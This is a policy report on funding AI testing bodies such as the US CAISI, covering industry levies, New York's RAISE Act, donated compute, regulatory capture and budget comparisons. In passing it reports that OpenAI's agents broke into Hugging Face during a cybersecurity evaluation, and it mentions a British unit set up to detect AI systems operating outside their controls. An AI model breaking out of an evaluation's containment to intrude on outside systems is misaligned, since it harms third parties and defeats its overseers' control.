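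Revenue from application fees rises and falls with the number of applications. To limit these swings, Congress sets a formula for the FDA's total fee revenue and takes 80 per cent of it from annual charges on approved products. An evaluation body's workload is also uneven, so annual charges should pay for its permanent staff.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers almost all of its budget from industry fees, but Congress excludes some work, such as developing rules for new types of reactor, because current licence holders shouldn't have to pay for it. The same reasoning applies to tests of Chinese open-weight models. Appropriations are a better source of money for those tests, because CAISI could hardly charge the Chinese developers and American developers could object to paying for work on a competitor's product.

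When reactors close, the remaining ones also have to cover more of the commission's fixed costs, and Congress has capped their annual fees to limit the increase. An AI levy would have only about five leading developers to charge, so losing one would have a much larger effect.

Hourly charges could help pay for incident response. Investigating the Hugging Face break-in, as costed earlier, would take 60 person-weeks, or 2,400 hours. At $300 an hour, the government could bill the responsible company $720,000. But an 11-person investigation team costs $3.8 million a year, so one such case a year would recover about a fifth of the cost. A levy or an appropriation would have to pay to keep the team ready.

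### New York's charge on developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and requires large developers to pay *pro rata assessments*, which divide a cost among them in proportion to some measure.

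MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the assessments as funding for the regulatory office, and notes that neither earlier versions of the bill nor California's similar law included them. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes a narrower purpose, covering the department's cost of administering the statements developers must file. If the narrower description is right, the charge could pay for clerks and lawyers but not for a team that tests models or investigates incidents. Anyone who wants to copy the provision should first check the statute's wording on what the money may pay for.

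The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It will probably cost them little. An office of ten people at a full cost of $200,000 each would need $2 million a year. Split equally among five developers, that would be $400,000 each, or 0.08 per cent of revenue for a company just above the threshold.

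New York's AI oversight office had to exist before it could collect any money. It made its first full-time hire in September, more than three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A new levy therefore needs start-up money from the public budget, perhaps as an advance repaid from later payments.

Enforcement may also need separate money. On 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The assessment covers the costs of the financial department, and the unit is outside that department. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations, but they are a bad source of operating money. They would bring in nothing in a year when every company obeyed the law, and an office that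 depended on them would have a reason to look for violations.

This kind of charge suits New York's department because it already bills banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them. NIST has no similar system for AI developers. More importantly, CAISI tests their models under voluntary agreements, so a developer could avoid a per-test fee by refusing to take part. A federal levy would have to apply to every large developer, including those that refuse testing, or come with a law that makes testing compulsory.

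### Dividing $84 million among five developers

IFP estimates that an equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year. If Congress charged five developers equal shares of that, each would pay $16.8 million a year. Congress could instead base the charges on revenue, but it would have to decide which revenue counts.

The companies in the table are invented. A, C, D and E earn all their money from AI. B earns $30 billion from AI and another $270 billion from advertising, software and other businesses.

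| Company | AI revenue | Equal charge | Equal charge as a share of AI revenue | Charge by AI revenue | Charge by total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $16.8 million | 0.03% | $42.0 million | $11.4 million |
| B | $30 billion | $16.8 million | 0.06% | $25.2 million | $68.1 million |
| C | $15 billion | $16.8 million | 0.11% | $12.6 million | $3.4 million |
| D | $4 billion | $16.8 million | 0.42% | $3.4 million | $0.9 million |
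| E | $1 billion | $16.8 million | 1.68% | $0.8 million | $0.2 million |
| **Total** | **$100 billion** | **$84.0 million** | **0.08%** | **$84.0 million** | **$84.0 million** |

An equal charge is simple and predictable, but it takes 50 times as large a share of E's revenue as of A's. A company at New York's $500 million threshold would pay more than 3 per cent of its revenue. If E left the field, the other four would each owe $21 million.

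A fee based on AI revenue would cost every company 0.084 per cent of that revenue, which the industry could easily afford. AI revenue is hard to measure, however, because B may sell AI as part of a software package and can dispute how much of the price is for the AI. Total revenue is easier to take from published accounts, but B would then pay 81 per cent of the bill, and its advertising sales have little to do with how dangerous its models are.

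Relying on one payer is also a risk. Company A supplies half the money when fees are based on AI revenue. Congress could cap each company's share at 30 per cent of the total, which would cut A's charge to $25.2 million, leave B's unchanged and double the charges for C, D and E.

Another option is to charge each company for the work it causes, since a developer that releases six models a year needs more testing than one that releases two. But this rewards companies for declaring fewer releases, for example by presenting a new model as a small update. A levy based mainly on revenue, with a minimum payment for small companies, avoids most of these problems.

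### Donated access, credits and staff

Companies already give AI bodies resources instead of cash. The most important is access to models before release. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported voluntary work with the British and American centres in October 2025. Pre-release access has no market price because the companies don't sell it to the public, and a government could not easily replace it with money.

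The British institute lost access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic for 17 days in autumn 2026, after the White House asked the companies to withhold them until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models. Its £60 million budget did not help it regain access. A budget should list access agreements as a condition for the work and include a plan for what testers will do if access stops.

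Credits for using AI models and computers have a price, but the amounts announced overstate what they are worth to the recipient. The largest recent example is Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes £100 million of government money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI is to give £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to relevant models. Anthropic is to give up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

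Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that two-thirds of the £300 million is not cash. The lab cannot use the credits to pay a biologist or rent a building. The announcement also does not say how many years the government's £100 million covers, so readers cannot calculate an annual budget. Company gifts create less of a conflict of interest here than they would at a testing body, because the lab's first tasks are to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccines. The conflict would grow if ministers later asked the lab to judge whether its donors' models help people make weapons.

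The chip maker Nvidia has pledged $250 million of computing over five years for AI safety research in Britain. That is about $50 million a year, compared with the institute's own budget of roughly $80 million. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reports that the computing is for British academic laboratories. British cloud companies will supply it, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). The pledge may help the institute indirectly, but it is not part of the institute's budget.

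To illustrate how to value such gifts, suppose a developer gives the Model Testing Office $10 million of model credits, a year's use of 100 graphics processors and five engineers. The Office expects to use 70 per cent of the credits, and could have negotiated a 20 per cent discount if it had bought them. All the prices are assumptions.

| Gift | Value in the donor's announcement | What the Office would have paid for what it uses | Saving in the Office's budget |
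|---|---|---|---|
| Model credits | $10.0 million at list price | $5.6 million | $4.0 million, its whole computing budget |
| 100 processors for a year | $2.6 million at $3 an hour | $2.6 million | Included above |
| Five engineers | $5.0 million at industry pay | $1.8 million | $1.8 million, if it leaves five posts empty |
| **Total** | **$17.6 million** | **$10.0 million** | **$5.8 million** |

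The middle column best measures the resources the Office gains, and the last column shows how much less money it has to ask for. Both are well below the announced value. Even $4 million is an optimistic estimate of the saving, because donated credits usually run on the donor's machines and cannot replace the computers needed for classified tests.

Credits can still be very valuable, because heavy use of AI by staff could add $39 million a year to the CNAS estimate. A developer could donate that much computing for less than it would cost the body to buy. But once staff have built their tools around one company's models, the body has to pay for access or rebuild the tools when the credits end. Taking credits from several companies and budgeting for their expiry would reduce this dependence.

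Engineers on loan from companies know how the newest models work, but they have the clearest conflict of interest because they will probably return to an employer whose products the body tests. US law also limits such loans, because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act doesn't cover ordinary companies and criminal law generally forbids outsiders from paying federal employees for their government work. A foundation's fellowship is easier to arrange, as long as fellows don't test a former employer's models.

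### Do funders capture the bodies they pay for?

*Regulatory capture* means that a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Critics of private funding argue that staff will hesitate to publish a damaging result if their salaries depend on the company concerned. Donors can also fund harmless projects and leave dangerous questions unfunded. Industry may ask for something in return, such as a faster decision. Because only a handful of developers could provide funding, each could have more influence than a typical drug company has at the FDA.

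Supporters reply that a well-written law can remove most of these sources of influence. Companies can't withdraw a statutory fee the way they can withdraw a gift. Limits on donors prevent reliance on any one of them, and published agreements let outsiders see what a company received for its money.

Drug review offers the best test of industry fees because Congress introduced them there in 1992. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and agreed in return to meet deadlines. The Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose from 3.10 per cent for 1985–1992 to 3.47 per cent for 1993–2000, a difference too small to be good evidence that fees made the FDA careless.

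The deadlines are more troubling than the withdrawal rate. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to leave the market later for safety reasons or to need a severe warning. FDA officials disputed the data. If the finding is right, the harm came from the deadlines the agency promised to meet in exchange for the money, because reviewers would face the same time pressure whoever paid their salaries.

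Faster drug approval also has benefits. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that it saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life under the fee law, while unsafe drugs could have taken at most about 56,000. These figures reflect the combined effect of fees, deadlines and extra staff, so they cannot show what the same number of reviewers would have achieved on public money alone.

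Delays may matter less for AI than for drugs. Sick patients lose out when a good drug arrives late, and the FDA has to weigh that against safety. Delaying a new AI model by a few weeks mostly costs its developer money, although security teams may also wait longer for better tools. An AI body that promised to finish every test before a company's chosen release date would take on the same deadline pressure as the FDA but gain less from it.

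The fee law also shaped what the FDA worked on. At first, the agency could spend the fees on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring their safety after approval. Congress allowed some monitoring in 2002 and removed a time limit on it in 2007. The companies paid for the work they wanted done quickly, and other safety work depended on appropriations. An AI levy restricted to tests before release would likewise leave incident response dependent on appropriations.

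Statutory fees largely stopped individual drug companies from threatening the FDA's budget, since none could refuse to pay. The industry as a whole kept more power because the fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with industry representatives. If Congress doesn't renew the law in time, the agency loses the money for a large part of its review staff. Since 2007 the FDA has had to publish minutes of the talks and consult patient groups. The minutes allow others to object to a bad bargain, but they do not give patients comparable power.

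An AI levy could avoid this by having no expiry date, or by expiring in a different year from the body's other powers. Congress could also set testing standards itself instead of leaving the body to negotiate them with the companies that pay the levy. If the levy came with a minimum appropriation, a dispute over renewal would put only part of the staff at risk.

Governments can calculate how much money they would forgo by limiting what each donor can give. If the Alignment Project had allowed no donor to provide more than 10 per cent of its money, OpenAI could have given about £2.4 million instead of £5.6 million, making the fund £3.2 million smaller. For a fund that supports outside research, ministers could reasonably decide to take the money and publish the terms. A company gift to pay testers' salaries is much harder to justify, because the trial funded by drinks companies went wrong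 even though the money reached the scientists through a foundation.

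## Comparing recommended funding with existing budgets

Recommendations for CAISI's funding range from $26 million to $155 million a year, compared with an appropriation of up to $10 million. The $84 million that IFP recommends is 8.4 times the maximum appropriation, 5.6 times the $15 million that CAISI had in FY2026, and three times the president's request for FY2027. Because the ratio depends on the baseline, any comparison needs to state which baseline it uses.

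### The recommendations against three baselines

The table shows each recommendation as a multiple of the three baselines. It uses NIST's figure of $28 million for the request.

| Recommendation | Annual sum | Multiple of the $10 million appropriation | Multiple of the $15 million operating figure | Multiple of the $28 million request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, limited centre | $26 million | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
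| CNAS | $59.2 million | 5.9 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| IFP, equipped centre | $84 million | 8.4 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| FAS, CAISI+ | $67–155 million | 6.7–15.5 | 4.5–10.3 | 2.4–5.5 |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | 10.0 | 6.7 | 3.6 |

The $100 million figure has a weaker basis than the others because it is one legislator's judgement of the workload and no law contains it. Representative Obernolte withdrew his amendment in June 2026, so his bill would still authorise only $20 million a year. In July he told a hearing that the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, had said she would have supported the amendment, so the sum has backers in both parties.

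The choice of baseline depends on the question. The appropriation measures lasting support, the operating figure measures what CAISI could do in FY2026, and the request shows how far the administration's plans fall short. The loan in the operating figure was due to run out on 30 September. The ratio of IFP's estimate for an equipped centre to CAISI's budget then rose from 5.6 to 8.4, although IFP had not changed its estimate and Congress had not cut the appropriation.

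The ratios in that column are the lowest possible because the $10 million is a maximum. If NIST gave CAISI only $8 million, $84 million would be 10.5 times as much.

An equipped centre needs $74 million more than the appropriation, an increase of 740 per cent. The percentage looks dramatic mainly because the starting budget is so small. The dollar amount is more useful to an appropriations committee, which has to find the money.

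The CNAS and IFP estimates use 2025 pay rates, and the next budget that IFP hopes to influence is for FY2028. If costs rise by 3 per cent a year, $84 million in 2025 becomes about $92 million in 2028. The table also leaves out set-up costs. Spreading FAS's set-up estimate over five full years of operation would raise its annual range to $98–210 million.

### Why the recommendations differ

Most of the difference comes from what each version of the centre would do.

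| Estimate | Incident response | Highly secure facility | Posts | Cost per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, limited | Very little | No | About 57 | $456,000 |
| CNAS | Recommended, but without its own budget line | No | 100 | $592,000 |
| IFP, equipped | Standards work and help with the AI-ISAC | No | About 184 | $456,000 |
| FAS, CAISI+ | A full emergency directorate | Yes | 110–206 | $609,000–752,000 |

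IFP's two versions cost the same per post because IFP applies the same percentages for contracts and computing to both. One costs $84 million and the other $26 million only because it has more posts. CNAS's cost per post is higher mainly because it allows $200,000 per post for contracts, grants, events and travel, while IFP allows about $39,000 per post for contracts and grants.

At CNAS's cost per post, FAS's 110 to 206 staff would cost $65 million to $122 million a year. FAS's range is $2 million higher at the bottom and $33 million higher at the top, and the difference has to cover running the secure site and anything else CNAS left out. The larger staff therefore explains most of the gap between CNAS's figure and the top of FAS's range.

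The comparison is fairer if every centre has the same duties. Adding the basic incident-response service costed earlier, at $10.4 million a year, raises the CNAS total to about $70 million and IFP's equipped total to about $94 million. The IFP figure is slightly too high because IFP already includes some work on the threat-sharing network. A centre that both tests models and responds to incidents would cost roughly $70 million to $94 million a year without a highly secure site. Obernolte's $100 million is just above this range.

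### Comparisons with Britain

FAS lists CAISI's $10 million a year beside £100 million (about $125 million by its conversion) in "initial funding" for the British institute. The resulting ratio of 12.5 overstates the gap in annual spending because the British figure is launch money. The institute's budget for 2025/26 was £66 million, or about $83 million at the exchange rate FAS used, which is still a little over eight times CAISI's appropriation. Elsewhere in the memo, FAS puts CAISI's budget at roughly a tenth of its counterpart's, which is closer to the ratio of the annual budgets.

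FAS's lowest estimate for setting up CAISI+, $155 million, is about a quarter more than Britain's initial funding for its institute. The higher figure is plausible because CAISI+ would need a highly secure site, while Britain could give its institute time on national supercomputers.

Britain budgets separately for incident response. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the government's Budget of 28 October 2026 included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect AI systems operating outside their intended controls and respond to incidents. CAISI+ would do the work of both this unit and the institute, so a fair comparison adds their budgets together. If the £40 million covers four years, the unit will receive about $13 million a year, a little more than the $10.4 million estimated for a basic American service. If it covers two years, the unit will receive about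 $27 million a year, the same as the estimate for a fuller service with its own investigation board.

IFP uses a different yardstick. It calculates that if the US spent as large a share of its government budget on CAISI as Britain spends on its institute, CAISI would receive $850 million a year. British public spending is about £1.35 trillion a year. US federal spending is about $7.1 trillion, the total implied by the statement in Egan and colleagues that CAISI received 0.00014 per cent of the federal budget. The calculation has two steps:

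£60 million ÷ £1.35 trillion = 0.00444 per cent

0.00444 per cent × $7.1 trillion = about $316 million

This is 37 per cent of IFP's figure. A larger British budget narrows the difference but does not remove it:

| British budget for the institute | Share of UK public spending | Same share of US federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| £60 million a year, as in DSIT (2025) | 0.0044% | $316 million |
| £66 million, the 2025/26 figure | 0.0049% | $347 million |
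| £90 million, if the extra £120 million covers four years | 0.0067% | $473 million |
| £120 million, if the extra money covers two years | 0.0089% | $631 million |

The $850 million figure would be correct only if the institute's budget were about £162 million a year or Britain's total public spending were about £500 billion. Leaving benefits, pensions and debt interest out of the British total but keeping them in the American one would produce an error of roughly this size. IFP may have calculated the figure differently, but nobody should repeat it without seeing the working.

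Even the $316 million figure is questionable, because the British total includes local government while the American one excludes states and cities. Using about $11 trillion for all levels of American government gives roughly $490 million. Using the size of the two economies, about £3 trillion and $30 trillion, gives $600 million. The estimate can therefore fall almost anywhere between $300 million and $600 million, depending on the measure used.

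A more basic objection is that the cost of testing a model depends little on the size of the country. A test that takes 20 person-weeks in London takes about 20 in Washington, although the US economy is several times larger. Some other costs do grow with size, because a bigger country has more infrastructure to warn and more agencies to brief. Comparing budgets directly is therefore better than comparing shares. The direct comparison also supports IFP's main recommendation of $84 million, which is close to the British institute's $80 million.

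### Fighter jets, company spending and expected losses

IFP also points out that $84 million is about the price of one F-35A fighter jet, and slightly less than one hour of the defence budget. The second claim is right, since the proposed $831 billion for FY2026 works out to about $95 million an hour. But a jet is a single purchase, while the centre would cost $84 million every year, or about the price of ten jets over ten years. IFP uses the jet's *flyaway cost*, which covers building the aircraft but not fuel, maintenance or crew.

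These comparisons show that the government can afford the centre, but any other programme of the same size would look equally affordable, and they do not help to decide whether $84 million is better than $59 million. IFP's comparison with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory is more useful because CAISI and the laboratory compete for the same money. An equipped CAISI would cost less than half as much as the laboratory. A member of Congress could conclude that the sum is reasonable for NIST, or that transferring it from the laboratory would take a large part of the laboratory's budget.

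Egan and colleagues compare government spending on AI with that of companies. In 2025 Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were expected to invest up to $320 billion in AI development and infrastructure, about 3,800 times IFP's figure for an equipped centre. Most spending of this kind goes into computers that serve customers, so it can grow without giving evaluators more models to test. The comparison is more relevant to whether the industry could afford a levy, and to pay, because these companies compete with evaluation bodies for the same specialists. What companies spend on testing their own models for dangerous abilities would be a better comparison for a testing budget.

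CAISI's share of federal spending, 0.00014 per cent, is also a poor measure of whether its budget is adequate. The National Transportation Safety Board's $145 million request is only about 0.002 per cent of federal spending, and readers cannot tell from that percentage whether the board has enough investigators.

In principle, it is better to compare a budget with the losses it might prevent, because that takes into account what the money achieves. FAS argues that the potential costs of inaction far outweigh the cost of CAISI+, but it doesn't estimate those costs. The argument is easier to examine as a break-even calculation, in which the annual budget is worth paying if it is less than the loss from an incident multiplied by how much the centre reduces the yearly chance of one.

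| Loss from one incident | Reduction in yearly chance needed to justify $84 million | Equivalent to preventing |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 8.4 percentage points | One incident every 12 years |
| $10 billion | 0.84 percentage points | One every 119 years |
| $100 billion | 0.084 percentage points | One every 1,190 years |

The middle column shows how much the centre itself reduces the chance of an incident, which is much less than the full chance of one. A test helps only if a developer fixes the model or an agency prepares for the danger the test found. The developer might also have found the same danger without the centre.

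For large losses, the required reduction in risk is too small to measure. If an incident would cost a trillion dollars, cutting its yearly chance by less than a hundredth of a percentage point would justify spending $84 million, and cutting it by less than a tenth would justify $840 million. The argument can therefore show that some spending is worthwhile, but it is little help in choosing an amount. It is more useful for judging increases. Going from the president's $28 million to $84 million costs $56 million a year, so the additional staff would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $10 billion incident by a further 0.56 percentage points. They may find this harder than the first staff did, since even a limited centre would run the core tests.

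FAS and Egan and colleagues add another kind of loss, the benefits people would miss if a disaster led the public to reject AI. They compare a possible AI disaster to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which set back the American nuclear industry for decades. The lost benefits could be enormous, but their value depends on how the public reacts and how much good AI would otherwise have done, so including them makes the total cost less certain as well as larger.

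### Australia and its critics

Australian independent senator David Pocock asked in the Senate why the country's institute would get so much less funding than its British and Canadian counterparts. He called the government "really out of step with most Australians" on AI, according to Dudley-Nicholson. Tim Ayres, the minister, replied that the institute was one element of a three-part National AI Plan and had received "substantial investment". He said it would grow stronger over time and that his department was deliberately setting it up much like the British and Canadian institutes.

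*Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, calls for up to A$100 million a year for Australia's institute. It says the British institute receives 16 times as much as Australia's, which is about right on annual averages. It also calls A$100 million a rounding error in a national budget of A$735 billion.

For Australia, the gap is smaller when measured as a share of government spending. Its institute averages A$7.5 million a year, about 0.001 per cent of the A$735 billion budget, and Britain's share is a little over four times as large. At A$100 million, Australia would spend three times Britain's share. The ratio of 16 that critics prefer is the better measure for testing costs, but they should not combine it with the claim that the amount is trivial for a budget of that size. Canada is a much weaker example for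 them because its institute averages only about a third more than Australia's.

Ayres replied mainly about how the institute is organised and said little about its size. The institute sits inside a department, as the British one does, but it does not have the staff to do the same work. At an assumed A$250,000 per post, the first year's A$3.5 million would pay for 14 people and the later average of A$8.8 million a year would pay for 35, with nothing left for computing. A team of that size could advise ministers, study tests done abroad and run some of its own, but it could not match the British programme.

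The opinion article could have made a better case by arguing that Australia doesn't need to repeat every British test. Once an ally has tested a model, reading the results costs far less than running the test again. However, the ally may not share confidential findings or may lose access itself, as Britain did for 17 days in autumn 2026. The article reports that the British institute could test Anthropic's Mythos early while Australia could not, and attributes the difference to British funding. But the institute also had agreements with developers, so a larger Australian budget would not guarantee the same access.

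### The case against large increases

Government evaluators could duplicate tests that companies already run on their models. IFP's estimate largely avoids this problem because it assigns few staff to tests of general ability. The risk is greater in CNAS's estimate, where 20 of the 100 posts are for general evaluation and AI scientists, at a cost of $6.8 million a year. If those posts mainly repeated companies' tests, Congress could reasonably cut them.

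The duplication objection is weaker for tests that need government secrets, such as weapons information, or for results that a company has a reason to play down. Egan and colleagues argue that companies have too little national security knowledge and too little commercial incentive to manage such risks for the country. IFP adds that a government still benefits from checking industry's general tests, since it may need more precise answers than companies do. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cybersecurity evaluation, shows that private testing can itself go wrong. Obernolte told the July hearing that the break-in underscored the urgency of CAISI's mission, but a larger CAISI would have prevented it only if someone there had examined how OpenAI contained its agents. Duplication is a good reason to choose tasks carefully, and IFP's estimate already allows for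 much of it.

A second objection is that the centre could not spend the money well if it arrived all at once. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", but that testing experts are hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in industry. He said he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty". If all 184 posts in an equipped centre were two-year tours, CAISI would have to replace 92 people a year to stay the same size. Roll Call reports that Obernolte's bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He proposed removing the cap, but withdrew that amendment too.

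The British institute reached about 100 technical staff around two and a half years after its launch, adding roughly 40 a year. At IFP's cost per post, 40 additional posts cost $18 million a year. A centre that received $28 million in FY2027 and grew at that pace would need about $46 million in FY2028, $65 million in FY2029 and $83 million in FY2030. This suggests raising the request to $84 million over several years instead of asking for the whole sum in one year. Spending on computing and contracts can grow faster than staff numbers, but staff still have to plan the work and check the results.

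CAISI also competes with other science for money. The president's FY2027 request would cut the science agencies, including NASA and the National Science Foundation, by 31.3 per cent, or $10.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. It would cut the Commerce Department by 12.4 per cent and give the Justice Department 13 per cent more. On the day Kratsios supported more resources for CAISI, he also said that federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee says its bill balances competing priorities with limited resources, and the 2030 census will need substantial extra money from the bill's Commerce Department funding. An additional $74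 million for CAISI could instead pay for about 210 scientists elsewhere, at IFP's full cost of $350,000 each.

Supporters can answer that Congress finds money for Commerce Department security work when it wants to. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, received $235 million for FY2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The committee proposes $414.2 million for FY2027 in its bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The increase of $179 million is more than twice what CAISI would need to become an equipped centre. It is only a proposal and would leave less for everything else in the bill, but it weakens the claim that the department has no room for an increase of this size. The objection is strongest against funding CAISI by transfer, because other NIST laboratories would then pay for it.

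Some doubts are about the centre's purpose. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and has since been renamed, and Obernolte's bill would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Since 2023 it has moved from AI safety towards national security and the promotion of American technology. Members of Congress who want safety tests may fear that a larger budget would go to export promotion, while others may fear that a larger centre would become a regulator. Support for its funding has also been uneven. Egan and colleagues note that the Senate proposed only $6 million for FY2026, before Congress settled on up to $10 million.

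A unanimous committee vote to establish the centre in law suggests that it can win support despite these doubts. FAS observes that people who doubt particular AI risks often still support better tests, because tests can show whether the risks are real. Congress could also set aside money for specific tasks. For instance, it could provide $84 million and reserve at least $38 million of it for building and running tests, which is IFP's estimate for those two workstreams before support staff and computing. Members who distrust the centre's other work could then vote separately on the rest of the money.

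## Why a funded body may still fall short

A funded body can start testing only after officials release the money, managers hire people with it and developers provide models to test. Somebody then has to use the results. Any of these steps can fail while the published budget stays the same. The US centre had trouble with most of them in 2026, and a larger appropriation would have solved only part of the problem.

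### Money that arrives late

After Congress passes an appropriation, a US agency must wait for the White House budget office to release the money in portions, a step called *apportionment*. An agency that commits money before its release breaks the law. The budget office can make the release depend on an approved spending plan.

NIST's FY2026 spending plan was due at the appropriations committees around mid-March. A timeline in the slides that Gates and Szakal presented on 16 June lists "FY 2026 Spend Plan under Executive Branch review". The wording suggests that the review was still going on that day, with only three and a half months of the fiscal year left.

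An agency waiting to learn its budget can normally keep paying its current staff and contractors, but it can't safely offer new permanent posts, order computers or commission new tests. The wait was riskier for CAISI than for most programmes because its appropriation set only a maximum. The Technology Modernization Fund loan offered some protection because that money came from a separate account.

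A body also spends money differently when it arrives late. Suppose Congress raises the Model Testing Office's budget from $20 million to $25 million for one year, but the extra $5 million arrives on 1 July, three months before the fiscal year ends. Over a full year, that $5 million would have paid for 13 new posts. Even if all 13 people started on 1 July, they would cost only $1.2 million by 30 September. The Office would have to spend the other $3.8 million on contracts and equipment or lose it.

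A reviewer can spot this failure by comparing the date of the appropriation with the date the money reached the body, then looking at spending by quarter. A rush of contracts in September usually means the money came late or hiring fell behind.

### Posts that stay empty

Pay ceilings make recruitment harder but not impossible. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with bringing top technical talent into government although it pays less than the private sector. Once hired, a recruit who is waiting for a security clearance can build ordinary tests but can't work with weapons data, so a body may look fully staffed and still be unable to run its most sensitive tests.

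A hiring freeze can leave a body with money for staff it isn't allowed to hire. President Trump froze federal civilian hiring on 20 January 2025 and kept the freeze in place until mid-October, with exceptions for work such as national security. A technical centre inside a standards agency may have to argue for each exception.

Departures matter as much as recruitment. If each of the Model Testing Office's staff stays two years and each replacement takes eight months to arrive, each post is empty for eight months out of every 32. On average, 12 or 13 of the 50 posts would be vacant, leaving $4.5 million of the staff budget unspent each year. Cutting the replacement time to four months would fill about five more posts on the same budget.

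The British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. The British institute has an estimated 110 to 117 staff, so CAISI would have fewer than about 39. At IFP's rates, CAISI's $15 million for FY2026 would pay for about 33 people after overheads, contracts and computing. These figures don't suggest that CAISI has many funded but unfilled posts, though "more than three times" gives only an upper limit on its staff. Funding probably limited CAISI's size more than hiring did that year. Hiring would become the tighter limit if Congress suddenly funded the 184 posts of an equipped centre.

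Britain's institute may receive money for new staff faster than it can hire them. If its extra £120 million covers four years, it would pay for roughly 50 more people at the present cost per head. Filling those posts would take more than a year at the institute's past rate of about 40 technical recruits a year. Its headcount in early 2028 will be a better measure of what the increase achieved than the announcement was.

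Other parts of the British government have struggled to hire similar specialists. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, surveyed government bodies for its 2024 report *Use of artificial intelligence in government*, and 70 per cent described skills as a barrier to adopting AI. In 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that about half the digital and data roles advertised in civil service campaigns in 2024 went unfilled.

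### White House control of the US centre

In about April 2026, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI, according to a report in The Information that Reuters summarised. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. That same month the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

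On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. CAISI was already doing similar work.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. The Journal expected CAISI to continue testing internally. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, cites as background growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government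 effort" involving many agencies.

On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the reported restriction. He supported the NSA's role but asked them to let CAISI publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that CAISI's findings help outside researchers and help companies avoid unsafe Chinese models.

On 8 November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Burns's successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director. Two anonymous former government officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this could politicise the centre's decisions or lead it to soften its findings to suit the industry. Others thought a closer connection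 to the president might bring it more prominence and money.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, saying instead that Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science and technology advisers. A White House official had earlier been more direct, telling The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions. The administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. If the centre has fewer than 39 staff, those three make up more than one in 13 of them.

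The statement that the centre had stopped publishing is too broad. The list of its output kept by NIST includes several items that came out after the June order:

- an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, on 17 July
- an assessment of its successor, GLM-5.3, on 17 September
- practices for responding to AI incidents, issued in October with the NSA and CISA
- draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, on 24 November

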